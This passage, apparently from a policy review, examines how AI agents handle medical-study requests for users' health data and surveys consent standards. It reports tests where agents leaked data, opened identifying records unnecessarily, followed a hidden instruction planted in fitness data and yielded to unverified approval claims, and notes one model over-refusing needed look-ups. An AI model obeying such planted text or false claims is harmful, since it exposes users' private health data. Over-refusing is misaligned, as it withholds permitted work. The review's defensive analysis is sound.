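For the sleep study, the agent could list each recipient of the data and what its user has agreed to for that recipient, then build the file from the list. This takes almost no work, and the user could read the list herself.

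### Health records and watch data

Agents seem to protect data better when it is obviously medical. In AgentCIScope, they leaked medical conditions and treatment history less often than most other information, while they leaked personal preferences 85 percent of the time and travel bookings 77 percent. The user's phone-use logs look more like preferences than a diagnosis, so an agent may guard them less carefully than her medication list, even though the logs may make her easier to identify.

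The newest models did well in a small test on wearable data. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested agents in narrow roles, such as sleep coach, using invented people's records of sleep, heart rate and weight. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each went beyond their role in at most one of 20 runs, however they got the data. Six open-weight models went beyond theirs in 164 of 240 runs when they could see the whole record.

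Twenty runs can't rule out a serious problem, because a model that leaked 14 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of showing no leaks. In two of the four tasks, the user was also the person asking for her own data, so a "leak" there violated the agent's role but didn't necessarily harm her. The researchers were testing their own product, a system that filters what agents see, but the result for the newest models doesn't strengthen the argument for it.

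Leak tests usually measure only what an agent sends. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) also recorded what medical agents read. The tasks, such as assessing a patient's blood sugar control, required test results but no names or addresses. Four of the five models sometimes opened the identifying details anyway. Under the strictest rules, between 48 and 93 percent of these look-ups did not appear in the final answer, so a user who checked only that answer would have missed them.

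Claude Opus 4.8 never opened the details unnecessarily, and neither did GPT-5.5 under the two stricter sets of rules. But under one set, Claude skipped 15 percent of the look-ups that other tasks required. In a study, the same caution might lead to unwanted refusals.

### False approval, good causes and hidden instructions

A claim that access has already been approved can make agents much more likely to look up data unnecessarily. In Lee and colleagues' test, the three models other than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made unnecessary look-ups in about 1 percent of cases or fewer when the request was plain, but in 43 to 76 percent when the message claimed, without proof, that everything had been approved. Of the six kinds of pressure in the test, a claim to be a senior medical auditor had the least effect. Strict rules greatly reduced unnecessary access, but false claims of approval still worked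 in some cases.

In that test, the claims came from the person instructing the agent, whereas a study's claims come from a stranger. A stranger's word should count for less, but an agent that reads both as text may not treat them differently. Anyone can claim that a study has ethics approval, so the agent should look for the approval in a public register or ask the committee, using contact details that didn't come from the message. Even if the approval is genuine, the agent still needs the user's consent.

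Appeals to public benefit are harder to handle because they may be true. The user has said she is glad to help medical research, so a description of the patients who would benefit is relevant to her decision. The problem arises if the agent drops her other condition because the cause is good. Lee and colleagues didn't test such appeals, but *Privacy Collapse* (2026) suggests why they might work. It found that training a model to be more helpful can make it volunteer private details where they aren't relevant, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A model like that might try to help the researchers as well as the user.

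A fair test would send users and their agents the same data request, with and without a persuasive appeal. If the appeal gets 5 percent more users but 30 percent more agents to agree, the agents are too easily persuaded.

A hidden instruction is text in a document or record that tells an agent to do something its user didn't ask for. Kodathala and colleagues put one in a user's fitness data, telling the agent to add her weight and resting heart rate to a summary for her coach. When the open-weight models could see the whole record, they revealed one or both in at least 53 of 60 runs. Some may have included the heart rate simply because it seemed useful to a coach. When the agents had to fetch each kind of data separately, none of them revealed either.

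That contrast suggests that an agent should read a study's email and information sheet before it opens any health records, and then open only the records its user has agreed to share. This precaution doesn't depend on the agent spotting the trick.

### When data and permission pass between agents

The university may use an agent to collect data, and that agent may pass the data to one at the drug company. *PiSAs* (2026) tests for two kinds of leak in such chains. An agent can pass on a fact the task doesn't require, or it can save the fact in a shared memory that the wrong person's agents can read. The second kind of leak might never appear in a message.

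*Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents disclose more after seeing other agents disclose. If thousands of participants' agents met on a research platform, a cautious agent might share more because the others had sent everything, even though other users' choices aren't evidence of what its own user wants.

Conditions on a user's permission can be lost when one agent passes it to another. "Sleep data, for this project, with no copy for the company" may reach the third agent as "the participant consented". If, hypothetically, each handover preserved the conditions 95 percent of the time, they would survive five handovers only 77 percent of the time (0.95^5). The conditions should therefore be attached to the data rather than passed on in a summary.

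Withdrawal is harder still, because it has to reach every agent that kept a copy, and somebody needs a record of which agents those are. Jenkins and colleagues point out that this record creates its own privacy risk, since a log detailed enough to trace a medical agent's mistakes may contain intimate facts about the patient. They also note that legal duties attach to particular roles, such as the provider of a system, which are hard to assign in a chain of agents from different companies. The leak tests described here end when the agent finishes its task. To test withdrawal, researchers would have to revoke permission after the data had passed to other agents, then check weeks later which agents still held or used it.

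### When the provider gains from sharing

Tests of agents generally treat the agent's provider as neutral. Wu and colleagues, who built the permission assistant discussed in the last section, assume that outside tools may be malicious but that the agent and the software around it are trustworthy. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), the opponent trying to extract information is also an outsider. A test that counts only what leaves the agent does not count the provider's own access as a leak. Kodathala and colleagues note that the provider already has any data the model reads.

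There is evidence that a provider could make an agent more likely to share data without instructing it to act against its users. In AgentCIScope, Claude Opus 5 leaked information in 32.5 percent of tasks inside one company's software and 43.6 percent inside another's, so choices outside the model affect how often it leaks. *Privacy Collapse* found that training for helpfulness can have a similar effect. Providers also set the defaults, and OpenAI has already loosened one for connected health records. None of this shows that a provider has favoured a study for its own gain.

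An outside tester could look for such favouritism by sending an agent pairs of requests that differ only in whether the requester is a customer of the provider. The tester would need to repeat each pair many times, because agents often answer the same request differently. The provider shouldn't know which requests are tests. Without access to the provider's contracts, though, the tester might not know which requesters are its customers.

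### What invented cases leave out

In most of these tests, the user gives the agent a task that requires some sharing, so the agent only has to decide how much to share. When a research study asks for data, the request comes from someone other than the user, and the right response may be to send nothing. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* tests a situation closer to this, in which one model seeks private information from another. It scores both proper sharing and proper withholding.

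Because the users in these tests are invented, they also can't point out when the scoring is wrong. A real user might be content for researchers to see something a test forbids, or upset about something it allows. She might change her mind after a data breach, or learn years later that a "partner" received her records. Invented profiles can't show how often such things happen, or whether real researchers would accept a partial file or wait a week for an answer.

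A field trial could answer some of these questions without risking anyone's data. Volunteers would decide on real research requests themselves, and each volunteer's agent would only record what it would have sent. Some requests would contain false claims or hidden instructions. Volunteers would make their decisions before seeing their agents' decisions, and the researchers could then compare the two to count unwanted shares, unwanted refusals and deferrals. The trial would have to be fairly large, because an agent that wrongly shared data in 1 percent of the requests its users refused would still have about a 5 percent chance of handling 300 such requests without a mistake.

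## Designs for recording, checking and withdrawing an agent's permissions

An agent needs a way to tell a study what its user has agreed to, and to prove it in a later dispute, even if it judges every request correctly. Standards bodies and researchers have built several parts of such a system, mostly for biobanks, health apps and websites. Nobody appears to have combined them for agents that answer requests from medical studies.

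| Design | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data Use Ontology | Gives codes for the kinds of research a dataset allows | Standard, in use |
| FHIR Consent | Stores permissions in a format that health software can read | Standard |
| Global Privacy Control | Tells websites not to sell or share a visitor's data | Deployed |
| IEEE 7012, or "MyTerms" | Lets a person offer an organisation standard privacy terms | Standard since January 2026 |
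| Dwarna | Records a donor's consent to each study at a biobank | Prototype |
| Standard Health Consent | Manages permissions for many health apps in one place | Prototype |
| Demonstrated consent | Tracks and explains the uses of a donated sample | Proposal |
| Privacy Guardian Agent | Answers routine consent requests and passes on the rest | Proposal |
| Consent life-cycle | Defines the states a permission can be in | Proposal (formal model) |

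### Codes for research uses

Institutions word their consent forms differently, so someone has to compare each request for data with the wording of the original form. To reduce that work, GA4GH (2019), an international standards body for genomic and health data, approved the Data Use Ontology, a list of defined terms that software can read. One term allows any research, another allows only health, medical or biomedical research, and others add conditions such as ethics approval or a time limit. By February 2021, data holders had labelled more than 200,000 datasets with these terms, though one Japanese biobank network held nearly 99 percent of them.

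To use these terms, the user in the example would have to specify what she means by "not companies". One term limits use of the data to not-for-profit organisations, and another limits it to non-commercial purposes. A university that is helping to develop a drug for sale could meet the limit on organisations but not the limit on purposes. A drug company that studies a neglected disease at its own expense might meet only the limit on purposes.

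*Enhancing Data Use Ontology (DUO) for Health-Data Sharing* points out that DUO's terms are only descriptions in words. They don't separate what researchers may do, may not do and must do, which makes them harder for software to apply. The paper's proof of concept adds explicit rules, matches requests with datasets and drafts an agreement. The system would support the people who now make these decisions, not replace them.

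The ontology covers what researchers may do with a dataset, but not which of a person's records go into it. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, has a Consent format that can specify this. It can permit or forbid sharing by recipient, purpose, type of data and date. An agent could use it to record "sleep data for this university until 2028, but no medications". *Towards a comprehensive and interoperable representation of consent-based data usage permissions* describes related work at German university hospitals. A permission recorded in any format has no effect unless other software enforces it.

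Browser signals are much simpler. Global Privacy Control, which businesses covered by California's privacy act must honour, sends a single value that means "do not sell or share my data". Its simplicity helped it spread, but people can't use it to express a choice about a sleep study. Europe has no equivalent for general consent. An EU plan to let people consent through their browser settings never passed (Brückner, Kirsten and colleagues, 2023, *The Social Contract for Health and Wellness Data Sharing*). The Digital Omnibus included a similar proposal years later.

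### Terms that the individual offers

Under IEEE 7012, the user offers terms and the organisation accepts or refuses them, reversing the usual order. IEEE (2026) describes the standard as covering AI agents as well as websites and apps. A neutral non-business body keeps a list of standard agreements. The user's software points to one or more of them, the organisation accepts one, and both sides sign it and keep matching records. The standard does not cover bargaining over the wording.

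MyData Global's *MyData, on MyTerms* (2026) lists five agreements available at launch. Under the default, an organisation may use only the data it needs to provide its service, and only for that purpose. Another agreement covers AI training, and a third covers "Data for Good" projects and looks closest to a research request. Organisations can reject or ignore an offer, and the user's side can record either outcome.

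hendersoni's *MyTerms and the Great Online Privacy Re-boot* explains that a signed agreement is a contract, which becomes the legal basis for exchanging the data. But an ordinary contract isn't among the exceptions to the GDPR's ban on processing health data, so a European medical study would still need the user's explicit consent or a law that permits the research.

*MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)* (Curtis, 2026) is a draft protocol for software to carry out these exchanges. An AI agent could sign for its user with a cryptographic key if the user had signed a delegation to the agent. Each agreement's web address includes a hash, a short code computed from the text, so anyone can detect a later change to the wording. The draft is one person's proposal and was due to expire on 21 November 2026.

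The draft's rule for choosing between agreements would suit a research agent badly. If a user accepts both a strict agreement and a looser one, and the organisation supports both but requires only the strict one, the agents sign the looser one. An agent that shares health data should instead choose the strictest terms the study can work with.

### One place for health-app permissions

Standard Health Consent is closer to the user's situation because it deals with wearables and health apps. The 2023 proposal by Brückner and colleagues combined broad, dynamic and meta consent, and the project has since produced a prototype. *A user-driven consent platform for health data sharing in digital health applications* (Brückner, Dridi and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A user makes her choices inside a health app, then sees and changes the settings for all her connected apps in one place.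 She can allow or refuse sharing of her coded data for research and product development. The system stores only her permissions, and the apps hold and send the data.

When a user withdraws a permission, the system notifies the app, which is contractually required to act immediately. The app must also ensure that recipients respect the user's conditions, but the consent system cannot directly monitor how they use the data. *Enabling secure and self determined health data sharing and consent management* proposes adding a ledger and other tools to track actual use, but only as an early concept.

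A saved permission for unspecified research may also be too vague for the GDPR. As remedies, Brückner and colleagues consider having access boards approve each use, or treating saved preferences as guidance and asking for explicit consent for each specific study. Asking again suits an agent better, because the agent can remember the user's preferences without claiming that she has already consented.

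### Demonstrated consent and its critics

In the demonstrated-consent design by Barnes and colleagues, a language model explains to biobank donors what has happened to their samples. The whole system would work like this:

1. The donor talks to a researcher and gives broad consent, with any restrictions she wants.
2. The biobank creates a unique digital token for her sample on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter. The token holds a description of the sample, its location and her restrictions.
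3. When researchers request the sample, a program compares their study with her restrictions and grants access only if they match.
4. The biobank's software adds each use to the token's history.
5. The donor asks questions, and the model searches the biobank's documents before it answers.

Barnes and colleagues had no working prototype. Barnes is the founder and chief executive of AminoChain, which sells blockchain products for biobanks, and two of the co-authors advise the company. These ties are a reason to ask whether the system needs a blockchain, though they don't make the design wrong.

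Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent*, question whether a tamper-resistant ledger is needed. A private company would probably run the ledger, and donors would see it only through the language model. Donors couldn't check the record themselves, so an ordinary database might work as well. This seems the most damaging objection, since the main reason for a tamper-resistant record is that people can inspect it. Alexiou and colleagues suggest making the model optional and giving donors direct access to the ledger.

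They also doubt that the model would be accurate enough. Searching the documents first reduces invented answers but doesn't eliminate them, and nobody has established what error rate is acceptable. Cost is another problem, especially for small biobanks, because running a good model in-house requires expensive hardware. Using a commercial model instead creates another place where private information could leak.

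Deletion is difficult because the GDPR gives people a right to erasure and a blockchain preserves its entries. Barnes and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that might help but don't specify an implementation. Two of the critics had already worked on a more concrete answer, *Dwarna* (Mamo, Martin and colleagues, 2019), which describes a prototype for the Malta Biobank. Its blockchain stores each consent decision under a random identifier, and an ordinary database holds most other details. If the biobank deletes the link between the identifier and the donor, the old entries should no longer identify the donor.

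In another commentary, Bartlett, Bowden and colleagues (2025) object to personalised explanations. If the model words the request differently for each donor, it may be unclear whether all donors agreed to the same thing. A biobank could avoid this by giving every donor the same consent text and using the model only to answer questions about it.

### When the agent should act alone

*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes software that answers routine consent requests on websites and passes uncertain or risky ones to the user. It would show the user the part of the privacy policy behind each decision and let them review and override what it did. Freiberger treats the agent as decision support, not as a legal proxy, which fits the law on research consent.

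Freiberger's design would start by sorting users into types such as "unconcerned", based on their motivation and knowledge of privacy. That is a weak starting point, because models given only general information about people predicted their sharing decisions poorly. Freiberger also wants the agent to keep summaries of the user's preferences instead of a detailed history, because the history would be sensitive. But past decisions are the best guide to new ones, and a user can't check last year's decisions if the agent has deleted them. Keeping a full history on the user's own device would be a better compromise.

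For the permission itself, Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, offer an exact definition. A consent record names who gives consent, who receives it, the agreed rules, the stated goal and the action. The rules normally include a commitment from the receiver and an authorisation for the action, which applies while this condition is true:

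start ∧ ¬end

A permission is active while its starting condition holds and its ending condition doesn't. For the sleep study, it could start when ethics approval is confirmed and end when the project closes. The user could add a rule that the drug company gets no copy.

A permission begins as "negotiating". It becomes "active" if the two sides agree and "deferred" if they don't. (Elsewhere in this field, deferral usually means letting the user decide.) An active permission can then end in four ways:

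- "Honoured": the receiver followed all the rules and achieved the goal.
- "Violated": someone broke a rule.
- "Unrealised": the permission expired before anyone used it.
- "Renegotiate": one side withdrew.

In the model by Apeiron and colleagues, time alone never ends a permission, so an agent should make the user's next review date an ending condition. Sharing would then stop if the user didn't respond by that date. Withdrawal cancels the authorisation but doesn't recall data already shared, and the model has no way to withdraw after researchers have honoured the agreement. The model has not yet been built into a working system or tested with users.

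### Verifying and translating the example request

When the university's email arrives, the agent reads it and the information sheet before opening any health records. It then checks the study and its approval against a public register or with the ethics committee, because false claims of approval worked on some of the models Lee and colleagues tested.

GA4GH's Passport standard could speed up this step. A Passport is a digital credential in which institutions vouch for a researcher's affiliation and access rights, and *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access* (2021) describes using it with the ontology to authorise access to data. But GA4GH designed Passports for researchers applying to data collections, and researchers who email members of the public may have no similar credential. A valid credential also can't prove who is using the account, as UK Biobank found. If the user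 belongs to a data cooperative, the cooperative may already have answered some of these questions through its screening.

The agent next translates the request into standard terms and compares them with what the user has said.

| Part of the request | Closest standard term | What her instruction settles |
|---|---|---|
| The sleep project | Health, medical or biomedical research, for one project | She is willing in principle. |
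| The drug company | Not-for-profit organisations only, or non-commercial purposes only | She objects, but either limit could be what she meant. |
| Future uses | Health research or any research, depending on the information sheet | Nothing |
| Phone-use logs | None in the ontology, though FHIR Consent can list types of data | Nothing |

Once the terms are right, ordinary software can compare them consistently. Choosing the terms is riskier, because a language model would have to translate a long information sheet into them, and nobody appears to have measured how often it would choose wrongly. The agent should therefore show the user the original sentence beside each term.

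### Deciding and sending

The user's instruction is too unclear for the agent to decide alone, and even a prediction that she would agree, if it passed the sharing threshold, wouldn't be consent. The agent therefore asks her what role the company may have and which data she wants to leave out. If she had clearly refused all studies with company partners, the agent could decline without asking her.

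Suppose she agrees to the one project, refuses future uses and the phone logs, and lets the company see the results but not her records. If the university accepts these terms, she should confirm them with it herself, because it may have to prove that she consented. In Dwarna, donors must pass a short test before they give or withdraw consent to a study. If this university sets one too, the agent shouldn't take it for her, since a pass would show only that the agent understood the study. Requiring a test before withdrawal seems a mistake in any case, because people should be able to leave a study without passing one.

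The agent builds the file from a list of what the university may receive, so that it sends as little as possible. A similar step greatly reduced leaks in Goel and Gurevych's tests but didn't prevent them all. Software outside the language model should therefore enforce the list by letting the agent open only the agreed records and blocking any other field. The agent could offer nightly summaries with shifted dates, but the researchers may need finer data. No standard here defines how much detail a study needs.

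### Keeping a log and reporting to the user

The log should let the user, or someone she trusts, reconstruct what happened. It needs to contain:

- the email and information sheet as they arrived
- how the agent verified the sender, and what it couldn't verify
- the agreed terms, her answer in her own words and the expiry date
- the fields the agent sent, with a hash of the file
- the code the university uses for her record

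Permissions could be stored as in IEEE 7012, where both sides keep matching copies of an agreement, so neither could change it unnoticed. At the highest of the three levels of proof in Curtis's protocol, an outside auditor could confirm, without reading an agreement, that the parties had signed it. The user would still have to trust the organisation to keep to the terms, because a log can record what she agreed to and what her agent sent, but not what the organisation did with the data.

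For one user and one study, two signed copies of the record are enough, and a blockchain adds little. A shared ledger makes more sense when many institutions pass data between them and don't trust one another to keep the record. Health data should stay off any ledger. Jenkins and colleagues warn that the log is sensitive too, so the user's own device is the safest place for the full version, with an encrypted backup.

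Right after the transfer, the agent tells the user what it sent, who received it and how to withdraw. Later it reports new recipients and published results. It should put this information in the message itself, because when the Australian CTRL project emailed users about new uses, none of them logged back in. Demonstrated consent could supply the facts for these reports, but only if researchers recorded every use.

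### Stopping future use and recalling past use

Suppose the university takes on another commercial partner eight months later, and the user wants to withdraw. How much she can undo depends on where her data has gone.

| What she wants to stop or recall | What withdrawal can achieve |
|---|---|
| Data the agent hasn't sent | The agent stops at once, without anyone else's help. |
| New analyses of her data | They stop if the university acts on her notice and passes it to everyone with a copy. |
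| Stored copies | The university can delete the copies it knows about, though backups may take longer. |
| Finished analyses | Researchers can leave her out of the next analysis, but published results remain. |
| A trained AI model | Deleting her file doesn't change the model. |

When a user withdraws permission, the agent should notify every recipient in its log and any agents acting for those recipients, ask each to confirm, and follow up with those that don't. Standard Health Consent includes such notices for apps, but no standard described here provides a way to prove that a recipient has deleted every copy.

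The law also limits withdrawal. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use unlawful, and researchers can refuse to erase data if doing so would seriously impair the research. There are practical limits too, and Dwarna's policy is typical. When a donor withdraws, the biobank stops using her sample in new research and destroys the link between the sample and the data, but researchers can keep using data they have already processed. Mamo and colleagues say that removing processed data is usually impossible and would hinder research.

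Good de-identification can also make data harder to withdraw. If the university has destroyed the list that connects names with codes, it may be unable to find her record. The code in her log can identify the record only if the study has kept the codes in its data. The agent should ask at the start when the researchers will remove the codes and when they will finalize the dataset for analysis, then remind her shortly before each date.

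A stored copy of a user's record matters more than her inclusion in a published average, so the agent should focus on the stored copies. In a study of 10,000 people, one person hardly changes the average, and readers learn almost nothing about her from it.

Removing one participant's influence from a trained model is difficult because training adjusts the model's internal numbers using everyone's records, and usually no separate part of the model comes from her data alone. The developer can retrain the model without her data, but that may be expensive. To reduce the cost, the developer can divide participants into, say, 20 groups, train a smaller model on each group's data and combine the models' predictions. One withdrawal then requires retraining only one of the 20 models. The developer has to plan this before training, and the combined model may be less accurate.

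Faster methods try to remove a record's influence from an existing model, but an outsider would struggle to check whether they worked. Training with differential privacy limits from the start how much the model depends on any one person's data, but usually makes it less accurate. None of these methods changes copies of the original model that other people have already downloaded. Before the user agrees to a study, her agent should ask whether the researchers will train a model on her data and, if so, treat that as a separate permission.
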